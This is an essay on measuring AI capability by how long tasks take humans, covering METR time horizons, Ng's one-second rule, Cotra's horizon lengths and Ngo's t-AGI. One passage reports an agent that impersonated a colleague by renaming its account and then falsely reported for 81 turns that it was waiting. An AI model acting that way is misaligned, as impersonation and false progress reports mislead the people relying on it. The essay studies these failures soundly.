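# Human thinking time as a yardstick for AI capability and what it leaves out

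## What it means to measure AI by human time

Human time measures how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system is by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the system can do. A system that can fix a bug that would take a programmer two hours ranks above one that can fix only bugs that would take a programmer two minutes. Researchers have used this measure to chart AI progress over several years, and some forecasts of when AI will become dangerous start from it.

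Suppose a programmer is asked on her first day at a company to fix a program that crashes whenever a customer's name contains an accent. She reads the code, reproduces the crash, tries a repair that breaks something else, and then finds a better one. This takes two hours of working time, but two days of calendar time, because she starts on Monday afternoon and has to wait for access to a test server. An AI agent, meaning a language model with tools for reading files and running programs, might make the same repair in ten minutes. The agent might also be able to run unattended for ten minutes or for a whole night. People often confuse these four durations, but only the two hours of working time are human time.

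The best-known measurements of this kind appear in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the AI evaluation nonprofit METR updates from time to time. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes the quantity as the serial human labour that an AI can replace, where "serial" means that one step has to follow another. METR rejects the interpretation that a "two-hour" system can work alone for two hours. When AI agents succeed at a task, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they look up fewer things and often write a program in one go.

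An agent's running time is a poor guide to a task's difficulty, because a long run often reflects an error. Repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. It achieved nothing in 98 actions and 22 minutes.

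*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, defines a one-month task as 167 working hours, excluding nights and weekends. For very long projects, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a METR colleague's proposal to use the calendar time a large team would need, because a team can divide up much of the work that one person would have to do alone. The resulting numbers would not be comparable with those from the existing measure.

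Even working time depends on how well the worker knows the project. Kwa and colleagues compared how long METR's maintainers and outside contractors took to make the same repairs to METR's code. One repair was to a data-processing step that crashed because it could not find an output file's location. It took the maintainer 5 minutes and the contractor 81. On a harder repair the times were 20 minutes and 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes. The maintainers had what the paper calls context, meaning knowledge of past bugs, the code and the organisation's priorities that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. METR by convention times low-context workers, who are skilled but new to the project. A "two-hour task" on this scale may therefore take only minutes for somebody who knows the code well.

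### Why people want a unit of time

Researchers usually test an AI system with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score such as the percentage completed. These percentages have no common scale, so a score of 60% in school arithmetic can't be converted into a score in postgraduate chemistry. Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems fail too few of the tasks, and researchers then move on to a harder test with a new scale. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, recalls that people used to compare the simple problems of 2017 with the much harder ones of 2025 and judge by eye that there had been a lot of progress. Researchers can put both sets of problems on one scale by timing how long people take to solve them.

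Hours and minutes are also units that everyone understands. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credits the measure with "interpretable units" but finds that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with human time. People can easily read too much into familiar units, however. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) recounts that optimists have taken METR's chart as a sign that machines with general human ability are close, people worried about AI safety have taken it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives have changed strategy because of it. The chart does not measure the jobs that AI could displace or the likelihood of an AI takeover.

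Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested several alternatives to time as a measure of difficulty: a rating from 1 to 10, the years of education a task requires, or the share of people who succeed at it. Rein replied that ratings and success rates would probably track expertise, which existing benchmarks already covered. AI systems were solving olympiad mathematics but failing at errands not much harder than booking a flight, and he wanted a measure that would account for the errands. He thought the time a task takes people who already have the expertise comes closer to counting the actions it requires.

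Filan gives a good counterexample. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for someone who has learned how, but most people would call it harder. Measured by human time, the two are equally difficult. Rein accepts this because the measure is meant to leave out expertise. That seems reasonable when the expertise is in textbooks that an AI has already absorbed, but less so when nobody has yet written down the necessary knowledge.

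### A rule of thumb, a definition and a statistic

Some people use human time as a rule of thumb for what can be automated. In 2016, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng proposed such a rule, with a limit of one second of thought. A rule like this can have a few counterexamples and still be useful.

Human time can also define levels of AI. In 2023, Richard Ngo, a writer on AI forecasting, proposed the term t-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) for a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. Experiments can't disprove a definition, but this one can be hard to apply because nobody has a list of "most cognitive tasks" to test a system on.

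METR treats human time as a statistic. It times people on a set of tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks and estimates each agent's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The estimate has a margin of error and applies to the kinds of tasks and people in the sample.

Many misreadings confuse one use of human time with another. METR warns against concluding that a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours can be given any shorter job, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Kwa and colleagues similarly caution that their forecasts concern a one-month horizon on software tasks, which is a narrower achievement than Ngo's one-month AGI.

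### What the yardstick assumes

Measuring AI by human time assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. One reason to expect this is that each additional step is another chance to fail. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot fix its mistakes will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 200-step task about 13% of the time. Real systems can notice and undo some errors, so these figures only illustrate the tendency.

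METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. It wants long tasks whose steps depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which every repair exposes a new fault. Cotra doubts that many very long tasks are like that. Debugging one failing test is a natural one-hour task, since each action depends on everything before it, but a software project of many months may be a bundle of jobs that each take a few weeks. If that were entirely true, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks it probably isn't entirely true, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Her possible example of a "real" year-long task is a mathematician's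 year of struggling with a hard conjecture.

Measuring AI by human time also assumes that the timed tasks resemble the work one cares about. METR's tasks are mostly verifiable, meaning that a program can check the results quickly. Kwa and colleagues note that such tasks tend not to involve other people, scarce resources, surroundings that change on their own, or single mistakes that ruin everything. A task is messy if it has several of these features or unclear goals. Much knowledge work is messy, and so is much of ordinary life. The writer Benjamin Todd gives the example of getting a shelf installed, which involves choosing a place and a design, finding a contractor, agreeing a price and checking the result. Rein says that much of the challenge outside a test is "figuring out what the hell you should do in the first place".

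How much this matters is in dispute. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as contrived and the timed people as too few and too much like METR's own staff. METR concedes much of the point about the tasks. It also notes that developers can train AI on anything a program can mark, so automatically marked tests tend to overstate what AI can do. Better test design may not fix this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says it is an open question how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that is hard to judge or takes a long time to prove right or wrong, such as deciding what to research next.

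Somebody must also be able to finish the task, or there is no human time to record. Kwa and colleagues made sure people had completed every task in their set at least once, though not always while being timed. Timings are scarce for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR averages only the successful attempts. If four people try a task, and two finish in three hours while two give up after eight, the recorded time is three hours. Rein defends the practice by arguing that people fail for reasons that have little to do with the task, such as boredom, an unfamiliar tool, or a payment scheme that rewards moving on. That is fair for a task that most suitable people could finish, but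 much less so for one that nearly everyone fails, because the average then comes from people who were lucky or exceptionally able.

### Conjecture tasks and intervention tasks

These assumptions fit two kinds of work poorly. One is the conjecture task, whose hard part is finding an idea, hypothesis or question that nobody has yet supplied. The term covers much more than mathematics. For example, a café owner notices that sales drop every other Thursday and cannot work out why. Once somebody suggests that a street market across town draws the customers away, checking the dates takes ten minutes. Without that suggestion, the owner might have taken a day or a year to find the explanation, or never found it. One could record the human time as ten minutes or a year, or record no time at all, and each choice would rank the task differently.

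An intervention task can be finished only by acting on the world and seeing what happens. To learn whether a houseplant does better by the window, someone has to move it and check it three weeks later. The work takes perhaps five minutes. The rest is waiting time, calendar time in which a project can only wait for a result. The task is very short when measured in working hours, but a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would still need the three weeks. The programmer with the accent bug was also intervening whenever she ran the program to see whether it crashed, but she got her answers in seconds, so the waiting hardly mattered.

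### Safety timelines

A safety timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a level that calls for particular safeguards. Many AI developers have promised to tie their precautions to measured capabilities, so the forecast helps show when those precautions must be ready. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises one such level from the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. Rein gives the prospect of faster AI research driven by AI as METR's main reason for measuring software and research skills. If AI systems did most of the work of AI research, progress might become so fast that power became concentrated in one organisation, or that developers' methods for checking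 their systems stopped working before anyone noticed.

A forecaster who uses human time picks a target in hours, estimates the present time horizon and works out how many doublings lie between them. The wait is *d* × log₂(*T*/*h*), where *d* is the doubling time, *T* the target and *h* the present horizon. Suppose the present horizon is 10 hours, the target is 160 hours and the horizon doubles every six months. The target is then four doublings away, so the wait is two years. If the human times were overestimated and the present horizon is really 5 hours, the wait grows by one doubling, or six months. If instead the doubling time is really a year, the wait grows to four years. Kwa and colleagues make the same comparison with their own figures and conclude that errors in the growth rate matter far more than errors in the level. METR cites the AI Futures timelines model as an extreme case.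 One parameter in that model sets how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, and varying it can move the arrival of an "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

Even with better timing and a better growth rate, a forecast could use the wrong target. If taking over AI research requires finding good questions and waiting for experiments to finish, a system could pass 160 hours on software tasks and still fall short of the level that the safeguards are for, so the forecast date would be too early. The date could also be too late. A system that found in an afternoon an idea that people had missed for decades might reach a dangerous level while its measured horizon on ordinary software tasks was still well below the target.

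## Andrew Ng's one-second rule, 2016

Andrew Ng meant his rule as advice to managers. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) told readers of the Harvard Business Review that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, either immediately or in "the near future". He was then running an AI team of about 1,200 people at the Chinese internet company Baidu, and many executives were asking him what the technology could do.

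Ng explained that nearly all of AI's recent progress came from software that takes some input, A, and quickly produces a simple response, B. In the method used, supervised learning, engineers collect many examples of A paired with the right B, and an algorithm adjusts the software until its responses match them. In a photo tagger, A is a picture and B is a label for whether it shows people. In speech recognition, A is a recording and B is its transcript. His examples of paid work that takes under a second were watching security video for suspicious behaviour, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

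Ng meant the rule to help managers choose an input (A) and an output (B). He warned that one-second judgments are often part of a larger business process, and that it also matters to work out how they connect to the rest of the business. He repeated the rule to another business audience in January 2017 (Fortune, 2017). He was not measuring AI progress and did not time anyone. His rule also concerns a typical person, whereas METR times skilled workers. Because "the near future" has no date, a task that resisted automation for a few years would not have proved him wrong.

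### Why a second?

Ng's article gives no reason for the figure, but an older argument about the brain could supply one. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made it in 1982, and Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) restated it as the "hundred-step-rule" in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to react to its inputs and pass on a signal. At 5 milliseconds a step, half a second allows only about 100 steps in a row, though billions of neurons can work at the same time during each step. The best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) inferred that the brain cannot work like a conventional computer, which carries out stored instructions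 one at a time.

A deep neural network also does a lot of work in parallel and only a little in sequence. Its artificial neurons form layers, and each layer computes all at once before passing its results to the next, so the number of layers is the number of serial steps. Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who later co-founded OpenAI, used this to argue that a big network with 10 layers should be able to do a task that takes a person 0.1 seconds. Biological neurons fire at most 100 times a second, so such a task involves at most 10 firings in a row. He presented the prediction in a 2014 talk on sequence-to-sequence learning, a way of translating sentences with neural networks. It also appears as "The Deep Learning Hypothesis" in slides of his that Guerzhoy (2016) used in *Overview*, for a university course.

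Ng's one-second limit is ten times as long as Sutskever's, so by the same count it would require about 100 layers. Sutskever was writing about networks of 10 to 20 layers, but by the end of 2015 researchers at Microsoft had trained an image recogniser with 152. A one-second limit was therefore ambitious but not absurd in 2016.

In a January 2015 blog post, *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, Sutskever called the argument a plausible hypothesis and not a scientific fact, because real neurons might be much more or much less powerful than artificial ones. If the argument is right, one person's ability to do a complex task in a fraction of a second is strong evidence that a large network could do it too. But this shows only that suitable connection strengths exist, and training can fail to find them. Sutskever tried to train a network to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd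 number of ones. He succeeded with strings of 25 and 29 digits but never with 31, although a small network with the right connections can handle all three lengths.

The argument did lead to a famous success. Sutskever told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that it had motivated his image recognition work with Alex Krizhevsky, which produced far better results than anyone else's at the time. That success is good evidence about vision but weaker evidence for the general claim. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* reports that Sutskever and his Google colleague Jeff Dean both admitted in talks that the excitement rested on results, with little theory to explain why ten layers worked well in practice.

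Sutskever returned to the old slide in December 2024, when the translation paper won an award at the NeurIPS conference. He said the slide's conclusion follows if artificial and biological neurons are similar enough, and that he had chosen ten layers because researchers then knew how to train networks of that depth. In a passage reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he equated the tenth of a second with intuition, or "gut feeling", and contrasted it with reasoning, which he expected to make AI systems less predictable.

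The assumption about neurons is the weakest part of the argument. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites it as an example of "incredibly simplistic and fanciful" theorizing. Some evidence supports this criticism. In 2021 the neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to reproduce a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. If each firing counts as that many layers, a tenth of a second requires 50 to 80 layers and a full second 500 to 800.

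The time needed to label training data is a simpler reason for a limit of about a second, though Ng did not offer it. He wrote that a photo tagger needs tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures. A person who labels one picture per second would need about 28 hours to label 100,000, but about 50 working years if each label took an hour of thought. Short tasks were easier to automate partly because people could produce the examples quickly.

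### Tasks that are slow for people but were already automated

Computers could already do some tasks that take people much longer than a second. Ng did not claim otherwise, but a manager could easily draw the wrong conclusion from his rule. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which is very hard to do in one's head and which computers could do in the 1950s. Neural networks could do such tasks too, since a machine may need very few steps for something people have to do one step at a time. Sutskever trained a small network with only two hidden layers to sort ten numbers, each between 0 and 63, which might take a person half a minute.

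The best-known case came in March 2016, eight months before Ng's article, when the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Each player had two hours of thinking time before short time limits began, and Lee took more than ten minutes to answer one surprising move. If AI had been limited to tasks that take people a second of thought, a program this strong should have been a long way off.

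AlphaGo shows that a program can handle a task that takes people longer than a second by using a quick judgment thousands of times. DeepMind first trained a network of 13 layers on 30 million positions from games between strong players, with the position as A and the player's move as B. This network guessed the human move 57% of the time in one pass, much as an expert sees a promising move at a glance. DeepMind then improved it by having it play against itself, trained another network to judge who was winning, and added a search that tried out many continuations. The training data were easy to collect, even though the moves had taken players a long time, because a go server had stored the games.

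### Tasks that are quick for people but stayed hard

The rule also failed for picking up an unfamiliar object, which people do almost without thinking. In 2016, Google researchers trained a network on about 800,000 grasp attempts, made by up to 14 robot arms over two months. It still failed on up to a fifth of its attempts to grasp new objects. Most of the difficulty was in deciding where to put the fingers, which weakens the objection that grasping is not a "mental task".

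Reading a social situation is a mental task. In 2012 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, discussed a photograph of a man weighing himself while President Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale. Most people get the joke in a moment. A program would have to know how scales work, notice that the man can't see the foot, and understand why the bystanders are smiling. Karpathy thought computer vision was very far from being able to do this, and it still was in 2016.

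Ng himself later gave an example of this kind in *AI for Everyone*, a 2019 online course. He called the rule imperfect and described a self-driving car approaching a person with a raised hand. The person might be a construction worker signaling the car to stop, a hitchhiker, or a cyclist about to turn. A human driver can usually tell which at a glance. Ng considered the task too hard for the AI of the time because people gesture in so many ways that enough examples are hard to collect, and because a mistake could be deadly.

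The usual explanation for such failures is Moravec's paradox, named after the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make them very good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it slowly and with effort, even when the problem itself is not very difficult.

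On this account, a task may be quick for people because their brains do a vast amount of work they don't notice. Thinking time reflects the number of steps in that work, but not how much computation happens in each step. By Feldman's figures, a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, or around 10¹⁵ connections in total, so 100 steps could involve up to 10¹⁷ signals between neurons. The true number is much lower because most neurons are silent at any given moment, but half a second of thought still clearly involves a lot of computation.

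Taken literally, however, the paradox contradicts Ng's rule. According to Moravec, the things people do effortlessly are hard for machines, whereas Ng expected machines to do them soon. Ng was right about labelling photographs and transcribing speech, but Moravec's view fits grasping and social understanding better. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and rarely discuss tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves mostly tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes the two kinds of difficulty look like opposites. Erdil claims, more cautiously, that how hard a task is for people correlates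 at best weakly with how hard it is for AI.

Narayanan also notes that vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. Seeing objects evolved no later than grasping them, so evolutionary age alone can't explain why seeing became easy for machines first. The supply of examples is a better explanation, because the internet was full of photographs that people could label in a second each, while Google's researchers had to produce every grasp with a real robot arm.

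### The preparation behind a second of thought

An expert's quick judgment also depends on years of training. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second each. The radiologists recognised 70% of the abnormal ones, compared with 97% when they could look for as long as they liked. Someone without medical training could study the same films for an hour and do much worse. The task takes a radiologist under a second, but it would take a beginner years, including the training. Ng avoided this problem by specifying a typical person, but Sutskever's argument explicitly covers the rare expert. The same problem arose later for Richard Ngo's t-AGI, with the example of a physicist who answers a question in one second.

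The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeatedly criticized the rule. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he quoted it as an example of how far enthusiasts had gone, and suggested that deep learning might be "approaching a wall". In The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, he argued that whether something can be automated depends on the nature of the problem and the data that can be gathered. He added that hundreds of companies had started applying deep learning to radiology without yet replacing a single radiologist. Ng would have agreed with some of this. In his article, he called the need for data the "Achilles' heel" of supervised learning, and in March 2017 he told Lynch (2017) that AI was "still extremely limited" compared with human intelligence. Marcus was right that data mattered more than how long a task takes a person, but progress did not stop as he had suggested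 it might.

Two changes have since removed most of the reasons for a limit of one second. Language models learn mainly from ordinary text, where the next word serves as the label, so people no longer need to label every example. Models also trained on images can now explain photographs like the one of Obama and the scale. Language models can also write out intermediate steps before answering, so they can take far more serial steps than they have layers. Sutskever had told Beyer in 2015 that models capable of more sequential computation should be more successful. METR later estimated a time horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so Ng's figure was still roughly right for some language models three years after his article. Robots that handle unfamiliar objects have improved more slowly.

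## Richard Ngo's t-AGI and earlier forecasts by horizon length

Ng's rule gave a limit but not how fast it would rise, which later forecasters tried to estimate. The earliest discussion of AI "horizons" that AI Futures Project found for *Beyond The Last Horizon* is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, roughly one that makes the economy grow ten times as fast as before, and when somebody could afford it. Her estimates started from biological quantities such as the computing power of the human brain.

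### Cotra's effective horizon length

Training makes small changes to a model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Cotra's effective horizon length is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell with a given confidence whether such a change helped. She measured it in subjective seconds, meaning seconds of experience at a human pace. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word of a text, but it may take years when somebody learns to run a company. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* contrasts running a company with balancing a pole on one's hand and puts the difference at up to a factor of 100 million.

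The computation needed for training is proportional to the horizon length. In Cotra's formula, training takes *F* × *H* × *N* arithmetic operations, where *F* is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, *H* is the effective horizon length in seconds, and *N* is the number of horizons the model has to go through. *N* grows with the number of parameters, *P*, and Cotra estimated it at about 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸.

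For a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, she assumed a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), 10¹¹ operations per second and 3 billion parameters, which makes *N* about 6.5 × 10¹⁰. Training would then take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. With a horizon of one second and everything else unchanged, training would take 3,600 times fewer operations and cost about $60,000. For a transformative model, her median estimates were 10³¹ operations if the horizon was typically half a minute, 3 × 10³⁴ if it was nine hours and 10³⁸ if it was a year.

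This horizon measures how long training feedback takes, which can be very different from the time a person needs for the task. Moving a houseplant to the window takes five minutes, but it takes weeks to see whether the move helped. A customer service call lasts several minutes, but Cotra thought a model could learn much of the job with a horizon close to a single word, because much of the difficulty lies in producing sensible English. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, much shorter than a game.

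Cotra considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible. Her argument for a long horizon was based on how efficiently people learn. The language model GPT-3 had processed as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, yet it was much less useful than a person in nearly every job. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills from far less experience. Natural selection gave animals that ability over generations lasting months or years, so it might take a similar length of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

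She also gave reasons to expect a shorter horizon. An AI model can imitate experts, receive human approval for each step, or combine many short steps of reasoning. Some skills also carry over to longer tasks, as the rules of arithmetic do to longer numbers. The result depends heavily on how far this works. In one of her simple models, a fraction *q* of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, up to skills that play out over 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2.

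In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Cotra that he expected a lot of short-horizon training and a little long-horizon training to be enough. Epoch tentatively concluded that forecasters can't use horizon length to predict how much compute training will take, partly because such shortcuts save so much compute and partly because horizon length is very hard to measure.

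Cotra's overall forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes this to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. The horizons were not the main reason for the error.

The same post argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's short-horizon estimate, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are not yet AGI. This confuses how long a model must work before it gets feedback with how long a task takes a person. Cotra's short-horizon estimate was also for a model trained with 10³¹ operations, and nobody has come near that amount. If anything, the results favour short horizons, since models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do programming tasks that take people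 hours. But this evidence is confounded, because developers have also trained recent models on whether whole tasks succeeded.

### Ngo's scale

AI Futures Project acknowledges that the current use of "time horizon" comes more from Richard Ngo than from Cotra. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) wanted to replace the single threshold of "AGI" with a continuous scale. He defined a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. The system can run for any length of time and in any number of copies. Ngo set computing requirements aside because he expected that a system able to do a task could nearly always do it with a negligible share of the world's computers.

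| Time the experts have | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up a fact, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, giving a legal opinion, running errands online |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper, developing a new app |
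| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The scale stops at a year because Ngo thought people could almost always divide a longer project, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into parts that can be done without understanding the whole. That is doubtful in mathematics, where finding the right division is often the hard part. One commenter also objected that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes more than a year. An AI that could do every existing job but not learn a new one would still leave work for people.

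Ngo added a second number for systems that outperform whole groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any *n* people who work together on a task for time t, so a (1 day, 10)-AGI would beat any team of ten that had a day. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would beat all of humanity working together for a year. Nobody could run that test, as another commenter pointed out, so this end of the scale is useful only for thinking about such systems.

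Ngo expected AI to manage long tasks last, mainly because it is hard to stay coherent, that is, to keep working towards the same goal. This is especially hard for language models because the longer a task runs, the less it resembles their training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computation, for which Ngo cited Cotra, and more calendar time, so developers can collect fewer examples.

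He added that people still struggle with coherence even though evolution presumably selected hard for it. One commenter doubted that early humans needed to stay coherent for more than a day, and another replied that they had to plan many months ahead to decide where to live and hunt.

Later AI systems failed in the way Ngo described. AI Futures Project recommends watching Anthropic's model Claude play Pokémon. Claude spent hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes, forgetting where it was and repeating itself. People usually do better on a hard task with more time, but in METR's early tests, extra time did not help AI systems with tasks beyond their horizon.

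### What Ngo and Kokotajlo predicted

Ngo judged in 2023 that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. METR measured a 50% time horizon of about an hour in early 2025, but only on software tasks, whereas Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks.

Kokotajlo asked in the comments when AI would be able to pursue goals coherently over several days. Ngo offered a "very haphazard" guess that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, starting from one second, which put this ability six or seven years away, in 2029 or 2030. That growth rate means doubling about every 165 days. METR's measurements came close to it, with doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

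Ngo's date looks late for software, since Astral Codex Ten describes measured horizons as already close to a day in 2026. The comparison is rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and that its task set contained no task longer than 30 hours.

Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He thought that systems good at all half-hour tasks would soon manage much longer ones, and that they would also speed up AI research. He set out his guesses, in seconds, beside his own reading of Ngo's:

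| Year | Ngo's view, as Kokotajlo read it | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | Infinity |

Measured horizons on software grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, as Kokotajlo predicted, but the numbers in both columns were far too low for software. The best system in early 2025 could do software tasks of about 900 seconds with 80% reliability. Kokotajlo meant nearly all intellectual tasks of a given length, and the numbers may be less wrong for those. "Infinity" stands for a runaway acceleration of progress, and the date for that prediction had not yet arrived at the end of 2026.

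Ngo also listed things he thought neural networks would more likely than not do by the end of 2025. METR's measurements fit his prediction that they would design, code and distribute whole apps, though not the most complex ones. He was too optimistic in predicting that they would beat any human on any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. In May 2025, the best system completed only about 42% of OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes each. He was right that the best humans would still be better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. Other items, such as outdoing most peer reviewers or writing award-winning short stories, have no agreed measure.

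### Experts who can answer in a second

Steven Byrnes, another commenter, objected that Ngo's measure leaves out what a person learned before starting the task. The physicist Edward Witten can instantly answer many questions about string theory using intuitions he built up over years, and no AI of 2023 could match his answers. Byrnes suggested measuring how long it would take to train someone to do the task. He adapted the idea from Cal Newport, who asks in *Deep Work* how many months of training a bright recent graduate would need. For language models, Byrnes replaced the graduate with a person who has read the entire internet. Even that person might need years of training to give some of Witten's one-second answers.

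He gave an example from his own work on a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over the design, he could immediately list the consequences of using a weaker laser. He had done the important work during those months, and the internet had nothing closely similar for a model to learn from.

Ngo replied that training time also misses some tasks that are hard for AI. An untrained graduate could finish a long video game, summarise a whole book or spend a month planning an event, none of which AI could do at the time. These tasks take a long time but little or no training, so t-AGI ranks them as hard and Byrnes's measure does not. Ngo also thought his scale already covered the lidar project, since spending a month designing a new lidar calls for a 1-month AGI. He thought it would be unfair to quiz an AI only on the questions one expert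 had been studying, because GPT-4 would know things about lidar that the expert did not.

Byrnes answered that Witten could choose the question himself, and that working out which questions are worth exploring is an important human ability. Ngo countered that an AI could also choose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes called the one-second limit cheating, since an AI that can't answer Witten's question in five minutes probably can't answer it in a thousand years. Ngo's whole point was to compare what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time.

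Ngo's replies defend his definition better than his forecasts. The definition requires a system to beat most experts on most tasks, so a system can meet it even if it fails on a few questions that only Witten can answer. On the forecasts, Byrnes pointed out that summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new lidar might each take a month, yet he expected AI to manage the summary soon and thought the design was "forever beyond LLMs" (large language models) without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that month-long tasks would not all become possible at once. He claimed only that they would become possible closer together than people would otherwise expect, and he thought an expert's month-long summary would be harder to beat than Byrnes assumed.

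"Forever" was probably too strong, given the open problems that AI systems solved in 2026. But Byrnes had identified why conjecture tasks are awkward for any measure based on time. Two people can both spend a month working, one following a known procedure and the other forming concepts that nobody has had before.

### Which tasks count as "most"?

Ngo's definition also depends on a list of cognitive tasks that nobody has written. A commenter asked how to classify a system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others. The reply was that t should be the level at which the system matches experts on most tasks, but that someone would still have to specify the tasks, perhaps by having a language model generate a sample.

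The choice of tasks can change the answer enormously. A system might beat experts at software tasks that take up to a day, but at other tasks only if they take a minute or less. It is a 1-day AGI if 60 of the 100 kinds of task on the list are software, but a 1-minute AGI if only 40 are. Chess is an extreme case. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, relays Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days, though nobody would have called them 1-hour AGIs. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time.

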